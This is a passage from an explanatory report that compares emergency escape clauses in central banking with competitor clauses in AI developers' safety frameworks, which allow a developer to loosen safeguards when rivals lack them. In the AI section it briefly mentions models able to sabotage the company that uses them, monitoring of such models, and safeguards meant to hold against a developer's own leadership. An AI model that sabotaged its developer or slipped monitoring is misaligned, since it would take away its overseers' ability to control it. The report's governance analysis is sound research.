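Haddad and colleagues measured these expectations with options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. An option to sell bonds far below today's price pays only if bonds crash, so its price reflects what investors expect in a crash. By comparing option prices before and after the announcement, they estimated how much support investors expected for each possible change in bond prices. If bonds would otherwise have fallen by 30 percent, investors expected the Fed to raise the fallen price by 35 percent, leaving a loss of about 5 percent. If bonds would otherwise have risen by 10 percent, investors expected support of 1 percent. At least half of the price gain came from the support investors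 expected in bad outcomes.

Such a promise may also prevent the crash, because investors who trust it have no reason to rush to sell. The ECB's OMT programme calmed bond markets in much the same way in 2012.

Other studies find a larger role for the purchases. *It's What You Say and What You Buy*, by Boyarchenko, Kovner and Shachar, attributes a third of the improvement in prices and liquidity to the day of the announcement, and finds further gains as the Fed released details and began to buy. The New York Fed, which ran the programme, published the study as a staff report. *The Fed Takes on Corporate Credit Risk* compares bonds the Fed could buy with bonds from the same company that it could not. The extra interest on the eligible bonds fell by 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) relative to the others after the two main announcements, and by another 5 after the Fed began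 buying. This comparison leaves out any benefit that both kinds of bond shared, so it probably understates the announcements' effect.

An exception that costs little to use looks attractive to a rule-maker, but the expectations it creates may outlast it. Haddad and colleagues found signs that investors still counted on the Fed after the programme had closed. The price of insurance against a crash in corporate bonds responded much less than before to signs of danger in the stock market. In the working paper, they wrote that such beliefs "persistently distort" prices, while the abstract of the 2025 version of *Whatever It Takes?* in the *American Economic Review* uses the milder word "alter". If Haddad and colleagues are right, the rule that companies must find their own lenders lost some credibility in 2020, even though the Fed lent them very little.

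### How the lending programmes ended

The Fed had already extended most of its programmes once, from September to December 2020. On 19 November, about two weeks after the presidential election, the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, refused to extend those that used CARES Act money again. He asked the Fed, in the U.S. Treasury's *Letter from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Status of Facilities* (2020), to return the unused funds so that Congress could spend $455 billion on other things. He requested 90 more days for four other programmes.

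Mnuchin said that he had helped to draft the CARES Act and believed that Congress meant the authority to make new loans to expire on 31 December. He also argued that the programmes had achieved their aim, since banks could again meet their clients' needs, as the law firm Orrick (2020) reported.

The legal reason was open to dispute. According to Labonte, the CARES Act only stopped the Treasury from investing more money after 2020. Section 13(3) governed whether a programme could continue, and required the governors' vote and the secretary's approval. The Treasury had already invested far more than the programmes were using, so they could have carried on without new money. Use of the programmes Mnuchin closed was still rising, while use of the four he extended was falling.

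The Fed replied that it would prefer to keep the "full suite" of programmes as a backstop for a "still-strained and vulnerable economy", as quoted by Banking Dive. A day later, in *Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities*, Powell (2020) agreed to return the money and noted that the act gave the secretary sole authority over these investments. The exception ended because one of the two bodies that had to renew it declined. An approver can refuse for reasons that have little to do with the emergency, and designers of approval rules for AI developers will face the same difficulty.

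A new secretary could have reversed the decision in January, so Congress settled the matter in the spending law of December 2020. The law cancelled $429 billion of the CARES Act money and barred the Fed from making further loans through the programmes that had used it (the law firm White & Case reproduces the text). The Treasury may not use its other emergency fund to back new versions of the corporate, municipal or Main Street programmes. According to a statement in the Congressional Record (2020), the Fed now needs the approval of Congress for any programme that is "the same as" one of these. The ban did not cover the facility for asset-backed securities because it dated from 2008.

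Congress thus kept the escape clause but removed some uses of it. "The same as" is a narrow test, though, so a future Fed could try a programme that differs in a few terms.

The remaining programmes closed to new loans in 2021, the last of them on 30 July. Existing loans took much longer to clear. Main Street loans ran for five years, with a large final payment at the end. GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that borrowers had fully repaid 70 percent of the 1,830 loans by January 2026. Another 251 were still outstanding, although all should have closed by then. Higher interest rates had made repayment less likely.

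The Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (August 2026) put Main Street's actual credit losses at about $2.1 billion, against some $3.7 billion in interest, fees and other revenue. The Board still expected no loss to the Fed itself. The power to make new loans ended within a year and a half, but the Fed was still collecting on old ones six years after it opened the programmes.

### The bank lending programme of 2023

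The Fed used Section 13(3) again on 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Many banks had bought government bonds when interest rates were low. As rates rose, the bonds lost value, and depositors began to worry that a bank forced to sell them would run out of money.

The Bank Term Funding Program lent to any eligible bank for up to a year and accepted bonds as collateral at face value. A bank could borrow $100 against a $100 bond that would sell for $85. The Treasury offered $25 billion to cover losses. The programme met the test of broad eligibility because healthy banks across the country could use it. The government used a separate exception in deposit insurance law to protect depositors at the two banks that had already failed.

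Lending against face value is generous, and the interest rate also became so generous that it is hard to call it a penalty. The rate followed market rates for one-year loans, and by late 2023 investors expected the Fed to cut rates. Banks could then borrow from the programme and earn more interest than they paid by leaving the money on deposit at the Fed. The Fed closed this loophole in January 2024, when loans had reached about $168 billion.

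The programme nevertheless ended on its original date, 11 March 2024, and the last loans fell due a year later. Unlike the 2020 programmes, it closed without a political fight. Its expiry date had been public from the first day, and the panic had passed long before it closed.

### The ECB's pandemic purchases

The ECB announced its Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme on 18 March 2020. It planned to buy €750 billion of government and corporate bonds, then raised the limit to €1.35 trillion in June and €1.85 trillion in December.

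The European Central Bank already had a programme for buying government bonds, started in 2015 with limits meant to keep it within the EU treaties. The bank would hold no more than a third of any government's bonds, partly so that its vote could never decide whether a country got debt relief. It would also divide its purchases among countries roughly in proportion to their population and output, a measure called the capital key.

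The ECB exempted the pandemic programme from the one-third cap. It kept the capital key as a guide but let purchases depart from it over time and between countries. Up to the end of May 2020, about a fifth of the government bonds it bought under the programme were Italian, while Italy's share under the key was about 17 percent. It also bought Greek bonds, whose credit rating was too low for the older programme.

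The ECB had set these limits itself, so it could lift them without outside approval, and it did so in a published decision. This was an amendment, but it applied to only one programme. The ECB promised to end the programme's net purchases once it judged that the pandemic's crisis phase was over, but not before the end of 2020. It postponed that earliest date twice, finally to March 2022.

The ECB did stop new purchases in March 2022, after buying about €1.7 trillion of bonds. The flexibility lasted longer, because the ECB reinvested the money from maturing bonds until the end of 2024. When Italian borrowing costs rose sharply in June 2022, it used those reinvestments to support the countries under pressure. In June and July it added about €17 billion of Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Greek bonds and let its holdings of German, French and Dutch bonds shrink. By then, rising interest rates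 were causing the pressure, not the pandemic.

### The German court's ruling of May 2020

On 5 May 2020, just as the ECB was loosening the limits for its new programme, the German Federal Constitutional Court held that the ECB had exceeded its powers when it started buying government bonds under the older one in 2015. The EU's Court of Justice had approved the older programme in December 2018, but the German judges called that ruling incomprehensible and refused to follow it.

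The German judges objected on grounds of proportionality, the requirement that an authority weigh a measure's benefits against its side effects. Buying bonds on such a scale lowers the return on savings, pushes up house prices and makes government borrowing cheaper. The judges found no evidence that the ECB had weighed these effects against its inflation goal. They ruled that the Bundesbank must stop taking part after three months unless the ECB showed that it had done so.

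The judges did not find that the programme broke the ban on financing governments. Their reasons included the one-third cap and the capital key, both of which the ECB had loosened in March. They said their ruling did not cover the pandemic programme, but it gave future challengers an obvious argument against that programme.

The dispute ended without the Bundesbank ever stopping its bond purchases. The ECB let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament, and parliament declared itself satisfied in July 2020. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 for defying the EU's highest court, but dropped them after the German government promised to respect that court's authority.

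The ruling was a late check on the exception, coming five years after the purchases began. It did force the ECB to explain itself to an audience that could hurt it. That would count as a gain under Lohmann's account of audience costs, though the documents went to officials and members of parliament and not to the public. The episode also shows the weakness of having two courts review the same programme, since the ECB could rely on the one that had approved it.

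### The EU's fiscal rules

EU rules on government borrowing contain an escape clause with a formal start and end. The rules generally require member states to keep deficits below 3 percent of output and work towards debt below 60 percent. The clause, added in 2011, lets governments depart from the required path during a severe downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole. On 20 March 2020 the Commission proposed using it, and finance ministers agreed three days later.

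Ending the exception was harder. In 2021 the Commission said it would look mainly at whether economic output had returned to its late-2019 level, which happened by about the end of that year. But the clause stayed in force for 2022, and in May 2022 the Commission recommended keeping it through 2023, citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices. The Commission therefore justified the last year of the exception with a different emergency from the one that had started it, even though the test for ending it had been public.

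The rules did return. The clause lapsed at the end of 2023, new fiscal rules took effect in April 2024, and that July the EU opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. Yet in July 2025 it allowed 15 member states to use a similar clause for individual countries to spend more on defence. Governments may have faced another emergency. The first use may also have made the second politically easier.

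### Did people still believe the rules?

Soon after the emergency, high inflation tested the central banks' main promise, to keep inflation low. Consumer prices rose by 9.1 percent in the United States in the year to June 2022, and by 10.6 percent in the euro area in the year to October 2022. If people had concluded that the promise no longer held, they would have expected high inflation for many years.

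Long-run inflation expectations mostly held steady. In every month from 2021 to 2023, the typical American household in the University of Michigan's survey expected inflation of between 2.7 and 3.2 percent a year over the next five to ten years, compared with close to 10 percent in early 1980. Professional forecasters surveyed by the ECB raised their long-run inflation forecast from about 1.7 percent in 2020 to about 2.2 percent in 2022, and later returned to 2 percent. Part of that rise was welcome, because the ECB had long struggled to get inflation up to its target.

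This is good evidence for the inflation promise, with some qualifications. Ricardo Reis, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued in 2021 that typical answers can be misleading, because a growing minority may expect high inflation before the middle of the distribution moves. The central banks also raised interest rates very fast from 2022, and people may have believed the promise only because they saw the banks act. In the United States, inflation was still above the Fed's 2 percent goal at the end of 2025.

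The surveys also don't cover the other rule that the central banks had set aside, the one against rescuing borrowers and propping up markets. On that rule, Haddad and colleagues' evidence from asset prices points the other way. People can trust a central bank to control inflation and still expect it to step in whenever bond markets panic.

Economists disagree about how much emergency policy added to the inflation. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman in 2008, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, concluded in a 2023 study that most of the early surge in the United States came from energy and food prices and from shortages of goods such as cars. They found that the tight labour market contributed little at first and more later. Inflation also rose in almost every rich country, despite different policies, which supports their conclusion.

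On the other side, economists at the San Francisco Fed estimated in 2022 that generous government support might have added about 3 percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021. Monetary policy may also have helped keep demand high. In September 2020 the Fed said that it would keep interest rates near zero until the labour market had fully recovered and inflation had reached 2 percent and was on course to exceed it moderately for some time. It was still buying bonds in early March 2022, when inflation was almost 8 percent. Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice-chairman, argued in 2023 that these commitments made the Fed react too late.

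The emergency loans are unlikely to be the cause, because they were so small. The Fed's total assets grew from $4.7 trillion in March 2020 to $7.4 trillion at the end of that year, and lending under Section 13(3) made up only about $100 billion of that. Most of the growth came from bond purchases, which needed no Treasury approval and had no expiry date. The Fed decided for itself when to end the purchases and did so late, whereas the emergency lending had a fixed end date and stopped early, perhaps too early.

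That comparison has limits. The purchases were not legally an exception, because the Fed can buy government bonds at any time under its ordinary powers. Their purpose also changed after the summer of 2020, from calming a panic to stimulating the economy. But the Fed had begun them as an emergency measure, and no rule required anyone to decide whether the emergency was over.

### The strategy reviews of 2025

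Both central banks reviewed their strategies in 2025 and kept the 2 percent target. The Fed had announced in August 2020 that after a period of low inflation it would aim for inflation moderately above 2 percent for a while. In August 2025 it dropped that idea, along with wording that had tied its policy closely to interest rates near zero. Powell said the planned overshoot had proved irrelevant because the inflation that followed was neither planned nor moderate.

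The ECB had adopted a similar but weaker idea in 2021, when it accepted that inflation might have to run slightly above its target after interest rates had been stuck near their minimum. In June 2025 it said instead that it would respond forcefully or persistently to large, lasting deviations from the target in either direction. It also kept all its tools, including bond purchases, and stressed that it must be able to adapt them quickly to new shocks.

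Both central banks had prepared for inflation that was too low, and they revised the promises that had looked worst in 2021 and 2022. Neither review specified what would justify another round of emergency bond purchases or when the purchases would have to stop.

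## What do AI safety frameworks say about loosening when rivals race ahead?

Like the two central banks, AI developers have written little about when their exceptions would end. They are more specific about how an exception may begin under a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its own requirements because a rival lacks comparable safeguards. Anthropic has had such an exception since its first policy in 2023, and OpenAI added one in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic reversed its arrangement, so that its strictest rules now apply only if its rivals are careful or far behind.

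### Anthropic's exceptions from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, said the company could envisage "a substantial loosening" of its restrictions in "a situation of extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it. AI also had to be useful for the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

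This resembles the war exception under the gold standard because the event would be rare and dramatic, and governments would have a say in whether it had happened. A commercial rival with sloppy safeguards would not have qualified.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, contained a much broader exception, which stayed in the policy through version 2.2 of May 2025. Under a note in the policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without measures equivalent to those Anthropic required of itself, and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the risk in that case. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

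The exception now covered any frontier developer, not just a rogue state, and Anthropic no longer had to consult governments first, only to lobby one of them. In 2023 Anthropic had imagined loosening its rules to stop another actor, but in 2024 it imagined loosening them because keeping them would achieve little. The note also set no minimum, so Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards to the rival's level or below as long as its own contribution to the risk stayed small.

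### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's clause is narrower and more detailed. The *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

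The clause applies if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that this could raise overall risk whatever OpenAI does, and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area". For example, a rival's poorly safeguarded biology model would not allow OpenAI to weaken its protections against cyberattacks. OpenAI must also meet four conditions.

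OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the scenario has occurred. Under Anthropic's note, a forecast that a rival was about to cross a threshold was enough, but OpenAI has to wait for the event. It is less clear how OpenAI would confirm it. OpenAI can buy access to a rival's released model, test its capabilities, and try to get around its filters. It can't see how well the rival protects the model from theft, or how the rival supervises models that it uses only internally. Yet the clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released. The summary in OpenAI's same-day announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases" a system, which would be much easier to check.

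OpenAI has since described this difficulty itself. Around the end of November 2026, after pausing training of its most capable models, which put it at some competitive disadvantage, it cited the pause as the sort of safety decision it has to make without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom, reports this and adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged a related problem. OpenAI wants to base shared capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, but perplexity values are hard to compare between labs. If a company can't easily compare its rivals' safeguards or capabilities with its own, "rigorously confirm" is a demanding standard, provided that the company takes it seriously. The clause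 does not require anyone outside OpenAI to check.

OpenAI must also "publicly acknowledge" the adjustment, which rules out a silent exception. Public notice is the main thing an audience needs to punish a bad excuse. But OpenAI set no deadline for the acknowledgement and did not promise to name the rival or list the safeguards it was relaxing. The Federal Reserve, by comparison, must publish its reasons within seven days of authorizing an emergency programme.

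The adjustment must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This condition contains the marginal-risk argument, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. Suppose 100 people want to use AI for an attack, and OpenAI's full safeguards would stop 95 of them while weaker ones would stop 80. If nobody else offers such a model, weakening the safeguards lets 15 more people through. Now suppose a rival releases an unprotected model that 90 of the 100 can use. Those 90 get help whatever OpenAI does. Only the other ten depend on OpenAI's model, so weakening its safeguards lets through an average of 1.5 more people, a tenth as many as before.

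The argument is sound for one developer acting alone, but the combined effect can be large when several developers relax their safeguards. Suppose that five developers offer such models, and that the ten remaining attackers try each model, with an independent chance of success each time. With full safeguards everywhere, an average of about 2.3 of the ten get help from at least one model. If all five developers relax their safeguards, about 6.7 do. Each developer could still truthfully report that its own change let through only about one extra person. OpenAI's condition covers its own adjustment, but it doesn't limit the total or put a number on "meaningfully".

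Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's and share information that supports this claim. The announcement leaves out the duty to share information. OpenAI's stated purpose is to avoid a race to the bottom, and the clause would achieve this between two companies that both honour one like it. If company A is less careful than company B, B may lower its safeguards until they are only slightly more protective than A's, but A may not use the clause to go below B. The clause does not restrain a company that hasn't adopted one. If the careless rival has no safeguards at all, almost any safeguards are more protective, and only the condition on overall risk limits how far OpenAI can lower its own.

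It may also be hard to say which company is more protective, since one may have better filters against misuse and the other better security against theft. OpenAI did not explain how it would weigh these safeguards.

### Can the clause excuse a Critical model?

The *Fortune* article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework partly supports this reading, because the relevant clause names both High and Critical systems.

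For Critical models, however, the framework separately requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The clause lets OpenAI adjust "the level of safeguards" it requires, but it is unclear whether a halt counts as an adjustable safeguard or as a ban that remains until the safeguards exist. The second, narrower reading is reasonable. Even on the wider reading, OpenAI would have to satisfy all four conditions, which the phrase "if a rival has released a similar one" leaves out.

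### Rivals in OpenAI's ordinary reviews

A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a second way, which may matter more than the clause. Before a release, an internal group of OpenAI's leaders assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI, the group must consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other things. It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

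None of the four conditions applies to this review. If the group concluded that a rival had already made a certain attack easy, it might accept weaker safeguards as sufficient without OpenAI ever invoking its escape clause. Outsiders might still learn of this, because the framework commits OpenAI to publishing its reasoning for major deployments. A higher baseline could also make the group more cautious, since OpenAI did not say which way this consideration should count. In central banking terms, a lenient reading would be a reinterpretation rather than an exception.

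The capability thresholds are better protected. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice in making a biological or chemical weapon with the help available from 2021 tools, so a rival's release in 2026 can't make OpenAI's model look harmless. Similarly, one weapons threshold in Anthropic's later policy uses as its baseline what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a developer has to admit that its model is dangerous before it can argue that rivals' actions excuse weaker safeguards.

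### Has OpenAI's rewrite removed the clause?

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework and bring together its new rules on monitoring, alignment and security. Constantin described this as a rewrite. OpenAI did not mention the competitor clause, but the post gives an idea of how much computing power such a clause could save a company in a race. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the computing it monitors.

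OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it still linked to the April 2025 edition. In a policy statement from about the same time, OpenAI cited the framework as requiring it to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, without mentioning the exception. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes new processes, such as safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from one stage to the next, which OpenAI presented as additions to its practice. It seems not to have published a new edition of the framework by then, so the clause presumably still stands.

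OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. It has no clause like the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI continues to use both, and when it introduced the newer framework, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

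Unlike the document that contains the competitor clause, OpenAI's May 2026 framework makes no allowance for what rivals do. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also counts much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Weaker safeguards might barely change the risk of thousands of deaths but still raise the risk of these smaller disasters. The restraint is limited, because OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable and can amend the framework, as long as it publishes material changes and its justification within 30 days. But to use the competitor clause, OpenAI would have to reconcile it with a text it published to satisfy regulators.

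OpenAI's later proposals would make the clause less necessary. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. Shared standards would keep more cautious companies from being at a competitive disadvantage. Altman and Brockman left open how to enforce the standards.

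### Anthropic's reversal in version 3

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 24 February, replaced the company's earlier clause with a different arrangement. The company said it made the change because of a collective action problem, in which careless developers set the pace if they continue while careful ones pause. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. That sentence was still in version 3.4 in July.

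Anthropic described its previous policy as a commitment to bring the risk from its models down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That isn't quite right, since the note in version 2 did take other developers' behavior into account. But the description fits the body of the older policy, and it suggests that the note played only a small part in how the company understood its promise.

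Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table with two columns of measures for each dangerous capability. One contains Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out "regardless of what any other company does". The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

How far apart the columns are depends on the danger:

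- For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, such as filters and limits on access. It expects to meet the industry recommendation too.
- For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, it promises protections at least that strong for a wider range of uses. The industry recommendation is tougher, and would probably require security around level 4 on a five-level scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. That level should withstand most attacks by the leading state hackers. Anthropic does not promise to reach it.
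- For models with enough access and independence to sabotage the company that uses them, it promises to report on their behaviour and on its monitoring, and again expects to meet the industry recommendation.
- For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it promises security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and outside review of its reports. The industry recommendation would require safeguards that even a developer's own chief executive couldn't get around. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but makes no guarantee about the safety of AI this advanced.

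Rivals also make the industry recommendations stricter, whereas a competitor clause loosens requirements. Anthropic thinks developers should protect their models against the strongest attackers outside any credible safety regime, so everyone else needs better security as more companies and states refuse to join one.

Anthropic used to be bound by its full standard unless it could point to a careless rival, but now it is bound only if it can point to rivals that are careful or far behind. For the most capable models, the difference is greatest when the evidence about rivals is poor, because a lack of evidence no longer keeps the full standard in force.

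| What the evidence shows about rivals | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one close rival is careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Only the company plans are firm |
| Too little to tell | Full safeguards | Only the company plans are firm |
| All close rivals are careful | Full safeguards | Anthropic must at least match them, or delay |
| No rival is close | Full safeguards | Anthropic must show that the risk is contained, or delay |

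The second row probably describes the usual situation, because developers know little about one another. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

### When rivals make the rules stricter

The last two rows of that table come from an appendix entitled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which sets out three scenarios.

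In one scenario, Anthropic is in the lead. It has developed, or is about to develop, what it calls a highly capable model, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The delay can therefore end because a rival has caught up, even if Anthropic still lacks that argument.

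In another case, competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic needs "strong evidence" that all competitors who have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. It will then meet or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can tell what that is, and delay if necessary. Because the evidence must cover all of them, the commitment doesn't apply if four competitors are careful and one is careless.

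In the remaining scenario, a competitor adopts a single measure that reduces risk significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything. This is the only one of the three scenarios that doesn't depend on having a highly capable model.

Anthropic defines a model as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Dramatic acceleration means double the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better algorithms together normally improve AI ninefold in a year, they would have to improve it about 81-fold, which is two ordinary years of progress in one. In the July revision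 Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. A model that could help design a new pathogen but couldn't automate research would not trigger the two strictest commitments.

So the appendix leaves out the case that competitor clauses are usually written for, in which Anthropic is level with a careless rival. Neither commitment to delay applies in that case, though Anthropic may still choose to pause. Anthropic stated this more clearly in version 3.1 of April 2026, describing the edit as clarifying a freedom it already had. By July, it had written into the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the three scenarios. That is discretion in the economists' sense, which the company was trying to limit when it first wrote a policy.

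### What a Risk Report must add

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. This is where the marginal-risk argument now appears. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and defends its decision to go ahead partly by pointing to the risk that others create anyway, the report has to cover four more things:

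- what Anthropic knows about how its models and safeguards, current and future, compare with those of relevant competitors
- how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy
- what it did to raise public awareness of the risks and to encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers

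The last item continues version 2's promise to lobby, but requires the company to report what it has done instead of pledging what it will do. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. This rule is useful because the two are easy to confuse. In the example with 100 attackers, a developer could report that it had raised the number able to get help by only 1.5 and omit that the total was now 92.

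If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, must join the executives in approving the report.

Anthropic's escape clause requires the company to describe its reasoning in much more detail than OpenAI's does. But unlike OpenAI's, it doesn't require the company to show that it remains safer than the rival, or that going ahead leaves the overall risk about the same. The only minimum level of safety is whatever the company's plans set, if they set one. Anthropic may also omit sensitive material from the published report, although it has to disclose that it has made redactions.

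Timing is another weakness. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between two reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks at the time, but the policy doesn't explicitly require that analysis to include the four additions. So the full argument could come months after the release.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind comes closest to having a clause like these. The February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework describes some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everybody adopts them. Under it, DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's protocols may also depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This is broader than anything OpenAI or Anthropic wrote in 2025. It sets no threshold that a rival must cross, and it doesn't require DeepMind to tell the public or stay ahead of the rival. It may be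 little more than a warning that the framework is not a promise.

The 2025 frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon contain no provision for lowering safeguards because a rival has none, and xAI's August 2025 framework appears to have no such provision either. Some of them do let other companies' products affect how a model's risk is judged. Meta's highest risk level is for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Read literally, this would exclude a model once a rival had released one that could do the same. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon likewise considers whether a model gives help beyond public research and existing tools.

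With this kind of moving baseline, a developer may never need an escape clause. Each careless release by another developer raises the level of what is already available, so the next model can more easily count as adding nothing new, and the company has no exception to announce. xAI's approach was less exposed to this problem, at least for misuse. Its 2025 framework required its models to answer fewer than one in twenty of the test requests for restricted information, a limit that didn't refer to rivals.

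### The provisions compared

None of the clauses that permit loosening has an end date. OpenAI doesn't have to restore its safeguards if the rival improves its own or withdraws its model. Anthropic has to make its case again in each new Risk Report, somewhat like the Federal Reserve renewing its emergency programmes. But a Federal Reserve programme closes if nobody renews it, while a model that Anthropic has released stays available unless somebody decides to withdraw it. The only end condition Anthropic wrote down is for its stricter requirements, which end when it loses its lead.

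| Provision | Trigger | Evidence required | Public notice | Minimum safeguards kept | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Extreme emergency caused by a reckless bad actor | Imminent catastrophe, AI useful for defence, consultation with governments | Public case as far as possible | None stated | None |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures | Serious risk to the world, small addition by Anthropic | Acknowledgement of overall risk, plus a case to the US government | None stated | None |
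| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other organisations don't adopt similar protocols | None stated | None stated | None stated | None |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and an assessment that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise | Acknowledgement of the adjustment, and information to validate the safeguards | More protective than the rival | None |
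| Anthropic, version 3.4, marginal risk (2026) | High risk across the industry, and a decision that relies partly on marginal risk | Four additions to the Risk Report | Risk Report, with redactions disclosed | Company plans | None, but each new report revisits the case |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, stricter conduct (2026) | Anthropic leads, or all close rivals have strong safety measures | Clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence about every close rival | None specific to the appendix | Strong argument that risk is contained, or at least the rivals' level | Loss of the lead, in the first case |

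## Have AI developers used these clauses or rewritten their rules?

Anthropic seems never to have used its competitor clause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which replaced the clause that February, the company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's record is less clear. Its framework requires it to publicly acknowledge any use of its clause, and its August 2026 post about Astra did not mention the clause. But OpenAI can also consider rivals' models in its ordinary reviews without announcing it, so the lack of an acknowledgment is weak evidence that rivals have had no influence.

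An unused clause may still be useful, as the threat of an override is in Lohmann's model. Anthropic's clause went unused because the company changed the rule first.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's main argument was that one developer can't keep the industry's risk low by stopping alone. It also said in its announcement that the old policy had become hard to keep. It had expected that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, models came close to the thresholds without clearly crossing them. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models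 were available by the time the trial ended.

The safeguards for the higher thresholds were a separate problem. RAND considers the top level of its security scale "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic's old policy had left the higher standards largely undefined, so the company could have kept its promise on paper by defining them to be easy to meet. It said it would rather rewrite the policy openly before reaching those thresholds.

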